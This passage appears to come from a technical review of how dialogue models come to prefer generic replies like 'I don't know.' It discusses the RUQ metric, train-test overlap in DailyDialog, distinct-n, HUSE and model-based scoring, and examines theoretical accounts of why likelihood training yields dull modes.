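Such a large rise in RUQ may have had so little effect for two reasons. First, the 95.3% was measured on training prompts, but the judges saw replies to test prompts, where even the best model still ranked "I don't know." above the reference about 64% of the time. Second, beam search could have output a third reply, as dull as "I don't know.", both before and after tuning. A count of how often each model answered "I don't know." would help separate these explanations, but Khayrallah and Sedoc do not report one.

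### Later studies

No later study seems to have published RUQ scores, so the figures above come from a single experiment on one English data set. Khayrallah, Akhtar and colleagues were well placed to repeat it, since two of them had devised RUQ and their 1,750 models came from a similar search over settings. But they mention RUQ in only one sentence, as an earlier way to evaluate dialogue systems, and report other metrics.

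Other researchers knew of RUQ, but it did not become a standard test. Krause and Vossen (2024), in *The Gricean Maxims in NLP*, reviewed 78 papers that apply Grice's maxims to language technology and listed Khayrallah and Sedoc's paper among eight on evaluating dialogue. Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen (2023), in *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in*, surveyed work up to 2022 and found no well-established metric for how informative a dialogue model's replies are.

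Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues (2025) made the closest later measurement in *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* They tested small language models trained from scratch on roughly as much text as a child might encounter. Each item pairs a question with two answers, one of which breaks a maxim. For example, "How do you prefer your tea?" is paired with "With milk." and "In a cup."

Like RUQ, their measure is the share of items on which the better answer has the higher per-token score. A model that chose at random would get 0.50. These are the results for the items about giving enough information:

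| Model | Trained on up to 10 million tokens | Trained on up to 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Baby Llama | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| LTG-BERT | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The average improved with more data only because of LTG-BERT and RoBERTa. These two models learn to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, so Askari and colleagues had to approximate the probability of a whole answer. GPT-2 and Baby Llama generate text from left to right, as dialogue models do, and their results hardly changed with ten times as much training text.

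OLMo-1B, a larger left-to-right model trained on 3 trillion tokens, reached 0.76. In an earlier study with a much smaller set of items, eight children aged about six or seven scored 0.58. OLMo-1B differs from the small models in both size and training data, so it's unclear which explains its higher score.

These scores are not directly comparable with RUQ scores. "In a cup." is a poor answer to one question, whereas "I don't know." fits almost any question and is far more common in conversation. The models also had not trained on the question-and-answer pairs, so the closest equivalent is RUQ on test prompts. Askari and colleagues suggest that models can prefer an uninformative answer because its words are more frequent in the training text. If so, small models have trouble favoring informative answers even when the alternative is not a stock phrase.

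## How far can the RUQ score be trusted, and what do other measures add?

Tuning raised the RUQ score on training prompts to 95.3%, but people hardly preferred the tuned model's replies, possibly because the model had memorised its training data. The score also depends on a single generic phrase and a single reference reply, so a high score does not rule out other kinds of dullness.

### Memorised replies

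Khayrallah and Sedoc trained their best model without ordinary dropout, which made memorising easier, so its high score on training prompts is weak evidence of how well it would do on new ones. They partly accept this limit, since they describe the score as a diagnosis of how well a model learned its training data compared with a generic reply. A low training score is still informative because it shows that the model does poorly even on replies it has processed many times.

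DailyDialog's test prompts may not settle the matter, because many of them are copies of training prompts. Wen, Luo and Mou (2022) found in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets* that 23.15% of the test pairs were identical to training pairs. They measured the overlap between two texts as twice the number of shared words divided by the combined length. To compare two prompt-and-reply pairs, they measured the overlap between the prompts and the overlap between the replies, and kept the lower figure. Two pairs with the prompt "hello" therefore don't count as copies if their replies differ.

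DailyDialog's conversations come from websites for English learners, and Wen and colleagues suspect that several sites carried the same teaching material. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models*, counted whole conversations instead and got nearly the same result. They removed 228 of the 1,000 test conversations (22.8%) because they duplicated training conversations. In the validation data, 17.7% were copies.

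Copies can greatly inflate a model's results. Wen and colleagues trained a small language model, T5-small, on DailyDialog and measured BLEU-2, which counts matching words and two-word sequences. The model scored about 34 on the original test set but only about 8 after they removed test pairs with an overlap above 0.80. In one case, the model answered "Nice to see you, Patrick." with "Bob! I hear your team won the match." This reply is identical to the reference, even though the prompt mentions neither Bob nor the match.

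Copies probably also helped Khayrallah and Sedoc's tuned model reach its BLEU score of 12.9, which is based on matching sequences of up to four words. Wen and colleagues tested six models on a cleaned version of DailyDialog, including two first trained on large amounts of other text, and the highest comparable score was 3.8. BLEU programs differ in their details, but a small model trained only on DailyDialog is unlikely to have done three times as well on truly new prompts.

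The copies may also have influenced the search for better settings. Khayrallah and Sedoc would have partly rewarded memorised replies when choosing both saved versions and settings if their data contained as many copies. That could help explain why the best settings they found had no dropout.

### An estimate for new prompts

A rough calculation shows how much the copies could matter. Suppose that 23.15% of the test pairs used for RUQ also appeared in the training data, and that each model passed on those pairs as often as on training pairs in general. If *T* is the test score, *R* is the training score and *d* is the share of copies, the score on the remaining prompts is:

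(T − d × R) / (1 − d)

For the best model, this gives (35.7 − 0.2315 × 95.3) / 0.7685, or about 18%, so it would have preferred "I don't know." on about 82% of the remaining prompts. For the default model trained on the original data, the test score of 12.2% implies about 7% on the same prompts. Tuning would still have helped on them, but by about 10 percentage points instead of 23.5.

These figures are only illustrative, because the two studies used different releases of the data. Wen and colleagues used the original file, downloaded in October 2021, while Khayrallah and Sedoc used a version distributed with the ParlAI toolkit. If copies made up only 10% of the ParlAI version's test pairs, the best model's estimate would be 29%. Near-copies would push the estimate the other way, because the calculation treats them as new.

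The assumed pass rate matters less for the best model, whose estimate would fall only from 18% to 16% even if it passed on every copied pair. Because Wen and colleagues released their cleaned data, a researcher could train the same models on it and replace the estimate with a measurement.

### The choice of phrase and reference

RUQ uses one phrase to represent every generic reply, but other stock phrases are common in DailyDialog. *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* (Csaky, Purgai and Recski, 2019) lists the 20 utterances with the most varied next turns. "Yes." comes first, with 173 occurrences, followed by "thank you.", and "I don't know." is not on the list. Evaluators can substitute another phrase, but Khayrallah and Sedoc used only "I don't know.", so their scores may understate how often the models favored some generic reply over the reference.

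Some reference replies are generic too. Csaky and colleagues removed 6.98% of DailyDialog's training pairs because their replies occurred with too wide a variety of prompts. If the reference is "I see.", a model can pass the RUQ comparison by preferring it to another stock reply.

If the filter catches most such references, they can shift a RUQ score by only about seven percentage points. But they complicate the comparison between filtered and original data, because the filtered training set lacks these pairs and the two training scores therefore cover somewhat different prompts.

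Sometimes "I don't know" is the right answer, or at least the right way to begin one. Wen and colleagues quote a DailyDialog exchange in which someone answers "Do you have a fever?" with "I don't know, but I feel terrible." We can reasonably expect a model to rank this reply above "I don't know." alone, because it adds something useful.

Khayrallah and Sedoc argue that a model should "know" its training data, but this argument does not extend to test prompts. A low score on test prompts shows a fault only if a better model would have scored higher, and even a perfectly fitted model might fail on some of them.

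### Reply length and entropy

Researchers also measure dullness from the words in a model's output. The simplest measure is the average number of words per reply, since evasive replies tend to be short.

Word entropy measures how rare the words are. For a reply *U* with |U| words, it is:

H(U) = −(1/|U|) × Σ log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of words in the training data that are *w*. Suppose "I" makes up 1 in 32 words, and "don't" and "know" each make up 1 in 128. They contribute 5, 7 and 7 bits, so "I don't know" has a word entropy of 6.3, the average of the three. If "we", "visited" and "Rome" make up 1 in 128, 1 in 8,192 and 1 in 16,384 words, "We visited Rome" has a word entropy of 11.3. Utterance entropy is word entropy multiplied by the number of words, which is 19 for the first reply and 34 for the second.

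Csaky and colleagues calculated these measures for human replies, for model output and for replies drawn at random from the training data. Their results also include distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number:

| Data | Source of the replies | Words per reply | Word entropy | Utterance entropy | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | Human | 14.1 | 8.39 | 122 | 36.2% |
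| DailyDialog | Random | 13.5 | 8.40 | 116 | 37.9% |
| DailyDialog | Model, lowest validation error | 8.6 | 7.30 | 64 | 14.9% |
| DailyDialog | Model, 150 passes through the data | 11.5 | 7.98 | 95 | 29.7% |
| Twitter | Human | 14.0 | 9.78 | 135 | 53% |
| Twitter | Random | 14.0 | 9.81 | 136 | 54% |
| Twitter | Model | 20.6 | 6.89 | 121 | 0.6% |
| Twitter | Model, filtered data | 29.0 | 6.48 | 157 | 0.5% |

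By all four measures, the model's replies on DailyDialog are duller than human ones. But random replies score about as well as the real ones because none of these measures depends on the prompt.

Length is also a poor guide on its own. The Twitter model wrote longer replies than people did, but only 0.6% of its two-word sequences were distinct. Utterance entropy can hide this problem because it multiplies by length. The model trained on filtered Twitter data had higher utterance entropy than humans, even though its words were much more common than theirs.

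Memorisation improves scores on these measures as well as on RUQ. The DailyDialog model's validation error was lowest early in training, but its replies kept getting longer and more varied after that. Csaky and colleagues suggest that identical prompts in the training and test data may be one reason many measures kept improving. They leave open whether the later replies were better.

### Distinct-n

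Distinct-n became the usual measure of variety after Li and colleagues introduced it. It is easy to calculate, but it falls as the test set grows because each new reply adds to the total number of words while repeating many words from earlier replies. Csaky and colleagues observed this even in human replies, so they recommend comparing models only on the same test set.

Using the same test set doesn't remove a similar bias against long replies. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, proposed a correction called Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD). It divides the number of different words by the number one would expect if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely:

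EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C])

*N* is the number of different words in the output, *C* is the total number of words and *V* is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 30,522, the expected number of different words is about 984 for an output of 1,000 words and about 29,400 for an output of 100,000 words. The denominator therefore grows more slowly than the output, which reduces the penalty for length.

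Liu and colleagues asked people to rate the variety of replies from ten methods of training dialogue models. On DailyDialog, distinct-1 had a rank correlation of 0.42 with these ratings, and its corrected version had 0.62. On film subtitles, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.65. Ten methods is a small sample, and raters were told to judge variety in light of a sentence's length, which may have favored the correction. The correction also has limits, since the corrected score still declined for longer texts on Twitter data.

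Neither version measures whether a reply is evasive, which matters because a model can learn many ways to say the same thing. Li and colleagues found that one technique for increasing variety mostly produced different wording, as in "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue".

To see how this affects the two measures, suppose the model in the earlier four-prompt example always answers "I'm not sure." A developer then trains it to vary its evasions without changing its scores for the references or for "I don't know."

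| Prompt | Output before | Output after | Does the reference outscore "I don't know."? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What color is grass? | I'm not sure. | I'm not sure. | Yes |
| Where did you go on vacation? | I'm not sure. | I haven't a clue. | No |
| How do I get to the station? | I'm not sure. | No idea. | Yes |
| Is the bank open today? | I'm not sure. | It's hard to say. | No |

Before the change, the output contains eight two-word sequences but only two different ones, "I'm not" and "not sure", so distinct-2 is 25%. Afterward, all nine sequences are different, so distinct-2 is 100%. The RUQ score stays at 50%, and the model still answers none of the questions.

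The two measures also rank Khayrallah and Sedoc's tuned models differently. The model trained on filtered data had a slightly higher distinct-2 (18.3% compared with 18.0%) but lower RUQ scores.

Distinct-n can even reward nonsense. As Wen and colleagues point out, a program that picked words at random would achieve the highest score.

### Human ratings

People can judge whether a reply fits the prompt, but their ratings depend on the instructions. Khayrallah and Sedoc's instructions gave "I work." the lowest score for interestingness. For the same question, they suggested a 3 out of 5 for "I like pancakes.", although that reply ignores the question. Under these instructions, a model can get a higher interestingness rating by going off topic. This may help explain why the tuned model trained on filtered data received the highest interestingness rating and the lowest coherence rating of the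 four models.

Raters who judge one reply at a time also have little chance to notice repetition. In Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, people rated both single replies and whole conversations on a five-point scale. Google's chatbot Meena scored higher than humans on single replies (4.19 vs. 3.85) but lower on whole conversations (4.11 vs. 4.60). Raters also found less variety and depth in Meena's conversations.

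### HUSE

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, combined human ratings with the model's own probabilities. Their measure, HUSE, tests how easily a simple classifier can distinguish the model's replies from human ones:

1. The evaluator collects human and model replies, 100 of each in their experiments.
2. Twenty crowdworkers rate how typical each reply is, and the evaluator averages their ratings.
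3. The model gives each reply a per-token score, as in RUQ.
4. The classifier guesses whether a reply is human by looking at the 16 replies with the most similar ratings and scores.

HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so it ranges from 0 when the classifier is always right to 1 when it can do no better than guess (a 50% error rate).

The evaluator can also run the classifier on the human ratings alone to get a measure of quality, HUSE-Q. The measure of diversity is HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q. It falls when the classifier can use the model's probabilities to find differences that the raters missed.

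Hashimoto and colleagues tested a model trained on 37.3 million comment-and-reply pairs from Reddit. They compared ordinary sampling with sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which makes probable words even more likely.

| Sampling | HUSE-Q (quality) | HUSE-D (diversity) | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Temperature of 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Lowering the temperature greatly improved the human ratings, but HUSE fell slightly because the replies became less diverse. Hashimoto and colleagues left out beam search because its output varies so little that HUSE would be close to 0.

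They also explain that distinct-n can miss this kind of problem because it counts variety across prompts, so a model with one memorised reply for each prompt can score well. HUSE can detect that such a model gives a very low probability to other good replies.

RUQ and HUSE both penalise a model for giving human replies low scores, but they measure different things. HUSE depends on how the developer samples from the model, and it can't be used to identify "I don't know." as the cause of a poor result. It can also show that a model is poor, but not that it is good.

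Human ratings are also costly. Fifty test examples were often enough for a reliable result, but each reply generally needed about 20 ratings. Khayrallah and Sedoc note that RUQ needs no human ratings.

### Scoring by an outside model

A second model can take the place of human raters. Mehri and Eskenazi used DialoGPT, which had trained on 147 million conversation-like exchanges from Reddit, to estimate how a listener would react to a reply. They wrote favorable remarks, such as "Wow! Very interesting.", and unfavorable ones, such as "That's really boring." If *c* is the conversation so far and *r* is the reply, the score is:

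Σ log P(favorable remark | c, r) − Σ log P(unfavorable remark | c, r)

In an invented example, one favorable remark has a log-probability of −12 and one unfavorable remark has −15, so the reply scores 3. An evasive reply should score lower because a listener is more likely to call it boring.

This method needs no reference reply, so it can score conversations with real users. But its scores agreed only modestly with human ratings. The version that did best overall on single replies had rank correlations with human ratings of 0.41 for how interesting a reply was, 0.27 for how specific it was and 0.21 for overall quality. The human raters agreed with one another much better, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three.

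Mehri and Eskenazi attribute some of the weakness to the Reddit data, which offers little practice in judging qualities such as consistency. They also warn that a developer could game the score by training a model to provoke the favorable remarks, and they do not consider the score a replacement for human evaluation. Khayrallah and Sedoc think the two methods serve different purposes, since RUQ measures one fault in the model itself.

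Other researchers have trained separate models to predict the quality of a reply, but these can also miss obvious faults. *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports that every trained metric in its experiments failed to detect degenerate replies. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019) found that one such metric gave most replies nearly the same score, averaging about 2.75 with a spread of about 0.34. Scores this close together can hardly distinguish an evasive reply from an informative one.

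## Why does likelihood training favour a reply that fits everything?

Likelihood training rewards a model most, on average, when the probability it gives each reply matches how often people use that reply. People seldom say "I don't know", but they use almost the same words each time. Informative replies are far more common in total, but they vary so much that each one can be rarer than "I don't know".

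### The counting argument

Suppose people answer a prompt with "I don't know." with probability *e*, and otherwise choose among *N* informative replies that are all equally likely. Each informative reply then has a probability of (1 − e)/N. The generic reply is the mode, the single most probable reply, when:

e > (1 − e)/N, which simplifies to e > 1/(N + 1)

In the film subtitles that Li and colleagues used, 0.45% of sentences contain "I don't know". If the generic reply has that probability (*e* = 0.45%), it becomes the most likely single reply once the remaining probability is split evenly among 222 informative replies, at about 0.448% each. A question like "What did you do today?" surely has more than 222 good answers.

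The 0.45% is only a rough estimate of *e*, because it includes longer sentences, such as "I don't know what you are talking about", and covers all lines of dialogue, not just the replies to one prompt. If only half of those sentences were the bare phrase, it would take 444 informative replies. But people may say "I don't know." more often after a question than elsewhere, in which case fewer would be needed.

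Real replies also vary in probability. "Fine, thanks." probably makes up far more than 0.45% of answers to "How are you?", so "I don't know." would not be the most likely reply there. But RUQ compares "I don't know." only with the reference, which could be any of the informative replies. At most 221 of them can each have a probability above 0.45%, because the total cannot exceed 100%. A perfect model would give the rest, however sensible, a lower probability than "I don't know."

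Researchers call this variety of acceptable replies the one-to-many problem. Csaky and colleagues write that it forces models to learn some "average" of the replies they have processed. The counting argument holds even without averaging, because a model could give every reply exactly the right probability and still rank the generic one first.

### Low-entropy distractors

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, give a more general version of the argument. They imagine training data in which bad outputs have replaced a share ε of the good ones. If there are *N* equally likely good outputs and *M* equally likely bad ones, each bad output is more probable than each good one when:

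ε > 1/(1 + N/M)

With a single bad output, this is the same as the earlier formula. Yoshida and colleagues work through two cases, both with ten bad outputs:

- A short sentence has 20 possible translations. The bad outputs outrank the good ones only if they make up more than a third of the data. (The paper's appendix prints 10 translations instead of 20, but only 20 gives this result.)
- A scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts. The bad outputs outrank the good ones if they make up more than about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ of the data.

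In the second case, one bad example in a trillion would be more than enough to give a perfectly trained model a bad mode. Sampling from that model would still produce a bad abstract only once in a trillion tries.

Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs low-entropy distractors. Entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread, and a distractor has low entropy because it takes few forms. "I don't know" is a genuine human reply rather than an error in the data, but it otherwise fits this description, and the mathematics is the same.

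An evasive reply is more likely to be the most probable one if evasion takes few forms. If people divided their 0.45% equally among ten evasive phrases, there would have to be about 2,200 equally likely informative replies, not 222, for the evasive phrases to be the most probable. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) applies the same reasoning to the refusals of chat models, which also take few forms. A refusal might be the most probable output even if the model has only a 1% chance of refusing. This would happen if the model had one standard refusal and 100 equally likely helpful answers.

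Sampling avoids this problem but is vulnerable to the opposite kind of noise. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story would have ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 would have none. The most probable story would still have no errors, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not.

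### What the argument implies for per-token scores

The counting argument compares whole replies, but RUQ compares per-token scores. One baseline is a model that ignores the prompt and always gives "I don't know." a probability of 0.45%. If the phrase has five tokens, its per-token score is ln(0.0045)/5, or about −1.08.

Li and colleagues observed somewhat higher scores, from −0.91 to −0.79. To convert them into probabilities, we need the number of tokens, which the paper does not give. It could be four, five or six, depending on how the software splits "don't" and whether the average includes the marker that ends a reply.

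| Prompt | Score of "I don't know." | Probability if 4 tokens | If 5 tokens | If 6 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How old are you? | −0.79 | 4.2% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| What are you doing? | −0.86 | 3.2% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| What is your name? | −0.91 | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.4% |

With six tokens, the network assigned the phrase a probability one to two times its overall frequency, and with five tokens, two to four times. Some increase makes sense because all three prompts are questions. The phrase's frequency therefore explains much of its high score, though perhaps not all. People rarely answer "What is your name?" with "I don't know," so even a probability of 0.4% may be too high for that prompt.

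Dividing by length changes how many informative replies it takes for the generic one to win. A score of −1.08 per token corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.34, as if the model were choosing among 2.95 equally likely tokens at each step. An informative reply wins if its own tokens are more predictable than that. For a reply of *n* tokens, this means a total probability above 0.0045^(n/5):

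| Length of informative reply | Probability it needs to win | Most equally likely replies that could all win |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 11.5% | 8 |
| 5 tokens | 0.45% | 221 |
| 10 tokens | 0.002% | about 49,000 |
| 15 tokens | 0.000009% | about 11 million |

Short answers do badly on this measure. If "Twenty-five." counts as two tokens, it would have to be the answer to "How old are you?" more than 11.5% of the time to outrank "I don't know." Film characters' ages vary too much for that, so even a perfect model would probably rank "Twenty-five." lower.

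Long replies have a much easier test to pass, but they can still fail it. With 15 tokens, about 2.95 equally likely choices per token are enough to produce eleven million replies. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, expresses the average unpredictability of a token as this number of choices. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, report a perplexity of 110 for a standard sequence-to-sequence model on Chinese social media. A better model would have a lower perplexity, and figures for different languages and tokenizers are not strictly comparable. But 110 is so far above 2.95 that human replies could easily be too unpredictable to beat the generic phrase on average, even for a perfect model.

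### Splitting a reply into word choice and word order

Wu and colleagues tried to derive the preference for generic replies, which they call universal replies, from the training objective. One of their examples is the prompt "I would add Metropolis to the list." People might reply that they love the film, praise its background art, mention its director or ask whether it is based on a book. Two French translations of the same sentence, by contrast, use nearly the same words.

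They begin by splitting the log-probability of a reply *y* to a prompt *x* into two parts:

log P(y | x) = log P(S | x) + log P(y | S, x)

Here *S* is the set of words in the reply. The first part is the probability of choosing those words, and the second is the probability of putting them in that order. This split is valid because a reply determines its own set of words, so it holds for any model, including one that never selects words and order in separate steps.

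#### Choosing the words

Wu and colleagues then treat the words as independent, so the probability of the set is the product of its words' probabilities. They argue that if a prompt has *K* valid replies, the best strategy is to give each word a probability proportional to its frequency across those replies. For the prompt about Metropolis, words like "film" and "is" would get more probability than "director" or "art". They also derive an upper limit on the probability of word selection, and this limit falls in proportion to 1/*K*.

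The independence assumption is false. For example, "art" is much more likely after "background", and a sequence-to-sequence model can learn this because it conditions each token on the ones before it. A model that has learned such connections does not have to build its replies from the most common words.

The derivation also has a slip in its algebra, counting a word only once when several replies share it. Under that count, the best strategy would be to give all the words equal probability. Counting every occurrence restores the result Wu and colleagues want.

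The upper limit holds even without the independence assumption. If *K* replies have different sets of words, the probabilities of those sets cannot add up to more than 1, so their average is at most 1/K. This counting argument shows that informative replies must have low probabilities when there are many of them, but not that any generic reply has a higher one. That also requires the same generic reply to be a likely answer to each prompt.

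Dialogue and translation differ in degree, and Wu and colleagues overstate the contrast when they take *K* to be about 1 for translation. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) measured how much several human answers to the same input differ from one another. Translations differed much more than corrections of ungrammatical sentences did.

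#### Putting them in order

For word order, Wu and colleagues use Bayes' theorem:

log P(y | S, x) = log P(y | S) + log [ P(x | y) / P(x | S) ]

P(y | S) is how common the reply is among all replies made from those words, regardless of the prompt. The prompt appears only in the second term. This step is also correct.

They then argue that the second term hardly matters, using three assumptions:

1. A universal reply follows a huge number of prompts, *M*, so the probability of any particular prompt given that reply is 1/M, which is close to zero.
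2. Once the words are fixed, universal replies take nearly all of the probability.
3. An informative reply follows only *K* prompts, so the probability of each of those prompts given the reply is 1/K.

Together these give, for an informative reply and a very small number ε:

P(y | S, x) ≈ P(y | S) / (P(y | S) + Kε)

The right-hand side no longer contains the prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on word order mostly teaches the model to produce grammatical sentences from common words, regardless of the prompt.

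#### Which steps hold?

The second assumption is the weakest. Wu and colleagues support it with Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. By their figures, the 1,000 most common words make up at least 69% of all text, which is plausible. But they calculate that a reply of *T* words contains at least 6.9*T* common words, which is more words than the reply has. The correct average is 0.69*T*.

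They also treat every reply made of common words as universal. "I went home with her" contains only common words, but it fits few prompts.

The meaning of *S* also changes during the proof. At first, *S* is exactly the set of words in a reply. Universal replies do not contain words like "Fritz", so none of them can share a set with "Fritz is really a good director". Later, Wu and colleagues also count replies that use only some of the words in *S*. This includes "Really good", but still not "I don't know."

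Their own data don't suggest that universal replies dominate. The training set had about 5.98 million pairs with 4.50 million different replies, so even if all the repetition came from a few universal replies, they would account for only about a quarter of the pairs. The assumption concerns replies made from a given set of words, so these counts don't directly refute it, but they make it hard to believe for most sets.

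The final formula also understates the effect of the prompt. Suppose "I don't know." appears once after each of 10,000 prompts, including the one about Metropolis, and the comment about the director appears once, after the Metropolis prompt. The generic reply is 10,000 times as common overall, but only 1 in 10,000 of its occurrences follows the Metropolis prompt. The two factors cancel, so the two replies are equally likely after that prompt.

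So a model that uses the prompt fully does not favour a reply just because it is frequent across the whole data set. A generic reply gains an advantage if people would often give it to that particular prompt, as in the counting argument, or if the model uses the prompt too little. Wu and colleagues may well be right that trained networks use the prompt too little, and they designed a ranking loss to correct this. But their derivation does not show that likelihood training must cause the problem.

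### Over-confidence and common tokens

Jiang and de Rijke blame the model rather than the number of valid replies. They suggest that sequence-to-sequence models are over-confident, putting too much probability on a few tokens at each step. The prompt's influence fades as the reply grows, so an early mistake makes later ones more likely, which they call a "snowball effect".

Their evidence comes from a single prompt, about recognising the brilliance in everyone. They trained one network with attention, which lets the decoder look back at the prompt, and one without. In both, the probability of the top token tended to rise through the reply. The network without attention began to repeat itself, and the one with attention produced the irrelevant word "overlapping".

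A model is over-confident only if it gives a token more probability than people's use of it justifies, and Jiang and de Rijke did not make that comparison. Rising confidence alone does not show over-confidence, because few continuations are likely after "I don't" and even a perfect model would be fairly sure of "know".

Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss*, propose a cause. Training adds up a loss for every token in the data, so common tokens contribute more to the total. Jiang and colleagues argue that the model therefore learns to favour common tokens, especially at the start of a reply, where there are no earlier words to guide it. They found these differences between the training replies and their network's output on test prompts:

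| Measure | Training replies | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that begin with "i" | 14% | 72% |
| Share of tokens that are "'m" | 1% | 5% |
| Share of tokens that are "not" | 1% | 5% |

The jump from 14% to 72% does not by itself show that the network is over-confident, because the network used greedy search, which always picks the most probable token. Suppose "i" had a 14% probability of being the first token after every prompt, and no other token had a higher probability. Greedy search would then start every reply with "i", even if the model's probabilities were perfect.

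Unequal frequencies don't bias a fully trained model, either. If people begin 14% of replies to a prompt with "I", the average loss is lowest when the model gives "I" a probability of 14%. A higher probability would raise the total loss on the other 86% of replies by more than it lowered the loss on the 14%. A network that is too small or has not trained for long enough could still give common tokens too much probability, which may be what Jiang and colleagues observed.

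They also tested Jiang and de Rijke's proposed remedy, a penalty for confident predictions. On film subtitles, it raised distinct-2 from 14.2% to 15.6%, and a version without an adjustable setting raised it to 18.6%. The two versions raised it less on Twitter, from 17.5% to 18.2% and 18.7% respectively. These gains modestly support the over-confidence account. A flatter distribution can change which token greedy search picks, but distinct-2 doesn't measure whether the model had given "I don't know." too much probability.

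### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Each explanation makes different predictions about random samples and about prompts with few valid replies:

| Explanation | Random samples | Prompts with few valid replies |
|---|---|---|
| Many valid replies share the probability | Generic replies appear about as often as in human conversation | The reference usually wins |
| The model is over-confident in common tokens | Generic replies appear too often | The generic reply can still win |
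| The model ignores the prompt | Generic replies appear about as often overall, but equally often after every prompt | The generic reply can still win |

The evidence from samples mostly favours the counting argument. Serban and colleagues noticed the problem in beam search output but not in random samples. They did not count generic replies, though, so they could have missed a moderate excess in the samples.

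Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, ran a more controlled experiment on translation. They trained Transformers of the same architecture and size to translate TED talks into English. They cut off the end of each source sentence, keeping between 0% and 100% of it in steps of ten percentage points, and left the English translation whole. The less of the source they kept, the more translations were possible.

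A sentence from one talk describes a design challenge that Peter Skillman introduced at TED. Given the full sentence, beam search produced a nearly correct translation that named Skillman and the competition. Given 30% of it, the output still mentioned TED a few years earlier, but the rest was only an offer to "tell you a little bit about this." Riley and Chiang describe the outputs in general as more boring the shorter the source was.

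They then drew 1,000 random samples for each test sentence. Beam search output had become much more repetitive as the source got shorter, but the samples were no more repetitive than human translations. This supports the idea that the problem lies mainly in the mode, not in the distribution as a whole.

Riley and Chiang also tested label smoothing, which made the distributions flatter but had almost no effect on repetition or on the length of beam search output. That counts against the idea that an overly peaked distribution causes these faults. But they did not measure generic replies, and Khayrallah and Sedoc found label smoothing helpful for dialogue.

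The counting argument cannot explain everything in this experiment. One output was "A child" repeated eight times, which no TED speaker is likely to say. A perfect model would give such a sentence almost no probability, so the output reflects a fault in the model. Riley and Chiang suspect that their networks make too little use of context. They point out that even a model based only on the overall frequency of each word would produce similar failures.

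There is also evidence that models can be less confident than they should be. Ott and colleagues trained translation models on data with different proportions of copied source sentences. The models produced too few exact copies when copies were rare in the training data and too many when they were common. When partial copies were counted too, the overall proportion was right. At low rates of copying, the models were spreading probability that should have gone to the exact copy over many near-copies.

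Stahlberg and colleagues found a similar contrast between tasks. In grammar correction, the best candidate had 40% of the probability on average. In translation, even 1,000 candidates together had less than half of the probability for all but a tiny fraction of sentences. They conclude that models spread probability too widely when many outputs are valid. The spread alone is weaker evidence for that conclusion than Ott and colleagues' comparison with the training data, because a perfect translation model would also spread its probability widely.

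Either over-confidence or under-confidence could make a dialogue model prefer "I don't know", so the preference alone doesn't show which problem the model has. For example, an under-confident model might give "I don't know" the right probability but shift half the probability of each informative reply to slightly wrong versions of it. Each informative reply would then score lower, while "I don't know" would score the same.

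A direct test would compare the probability a dialogue model gives "I don't know." with the share of people who give that reply to the same prompts. Li and colleagues' scores come closest to this, but they cover only three questions, and nobody counted how people answered them.

### Is the preference a fault in the model?

Khayrallah and Sedoc argue that a model should "know" the data it was trained on, so ranking "I don't know." above a training reply indicates a fundamental problem. But judging by the counting argument, a perfect model of human conversation could do the same. The disagreement is about what a model should learn from a training pair.

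Suppose "Where did you go on vacation?" appears once in the training data, with the reply "We went to Rome." A model that has memorised the data gives that reply a probability close to 100%, but a model of how people in general answer gives it perhaps 1 in 2,000, because most people went somewhere else or would phrase it differently. At that probability, the five-token reply has a per-token score of −1.52, lower than the −1.08 for "I don't know."

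Yoshida and colleagues draw the same distinction for translation. A small data set might contain only "Hello." as a translation of "Hola.", but "Greetings." and "What's up?" are also possible, and a good model should give them some probability. Their claim that a perfect model can have a bad mode refers to a model that matches what people would say, not one that has memorised its data.

The two standards give very different scores on training prompts. Csaky and colleagues report that 60,000 of the 72,000 different prompts in DailyDialog occur with only one reply. A model that had memorised the replies to these prompts would have a RUQ score close to 100% on them. A perfect model of people in general could score much lower, and its score would be about the same on training prompts as on new ones, because having seen a particular reply before wouldn't help it.

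Neither description fits Khayrallah and Sedoc's models exactly. The default model scored higher on training prompts than on test prompts, so it had partly memorised its replies. The tuned model's very high training score is much closer to what memorisation would produce.

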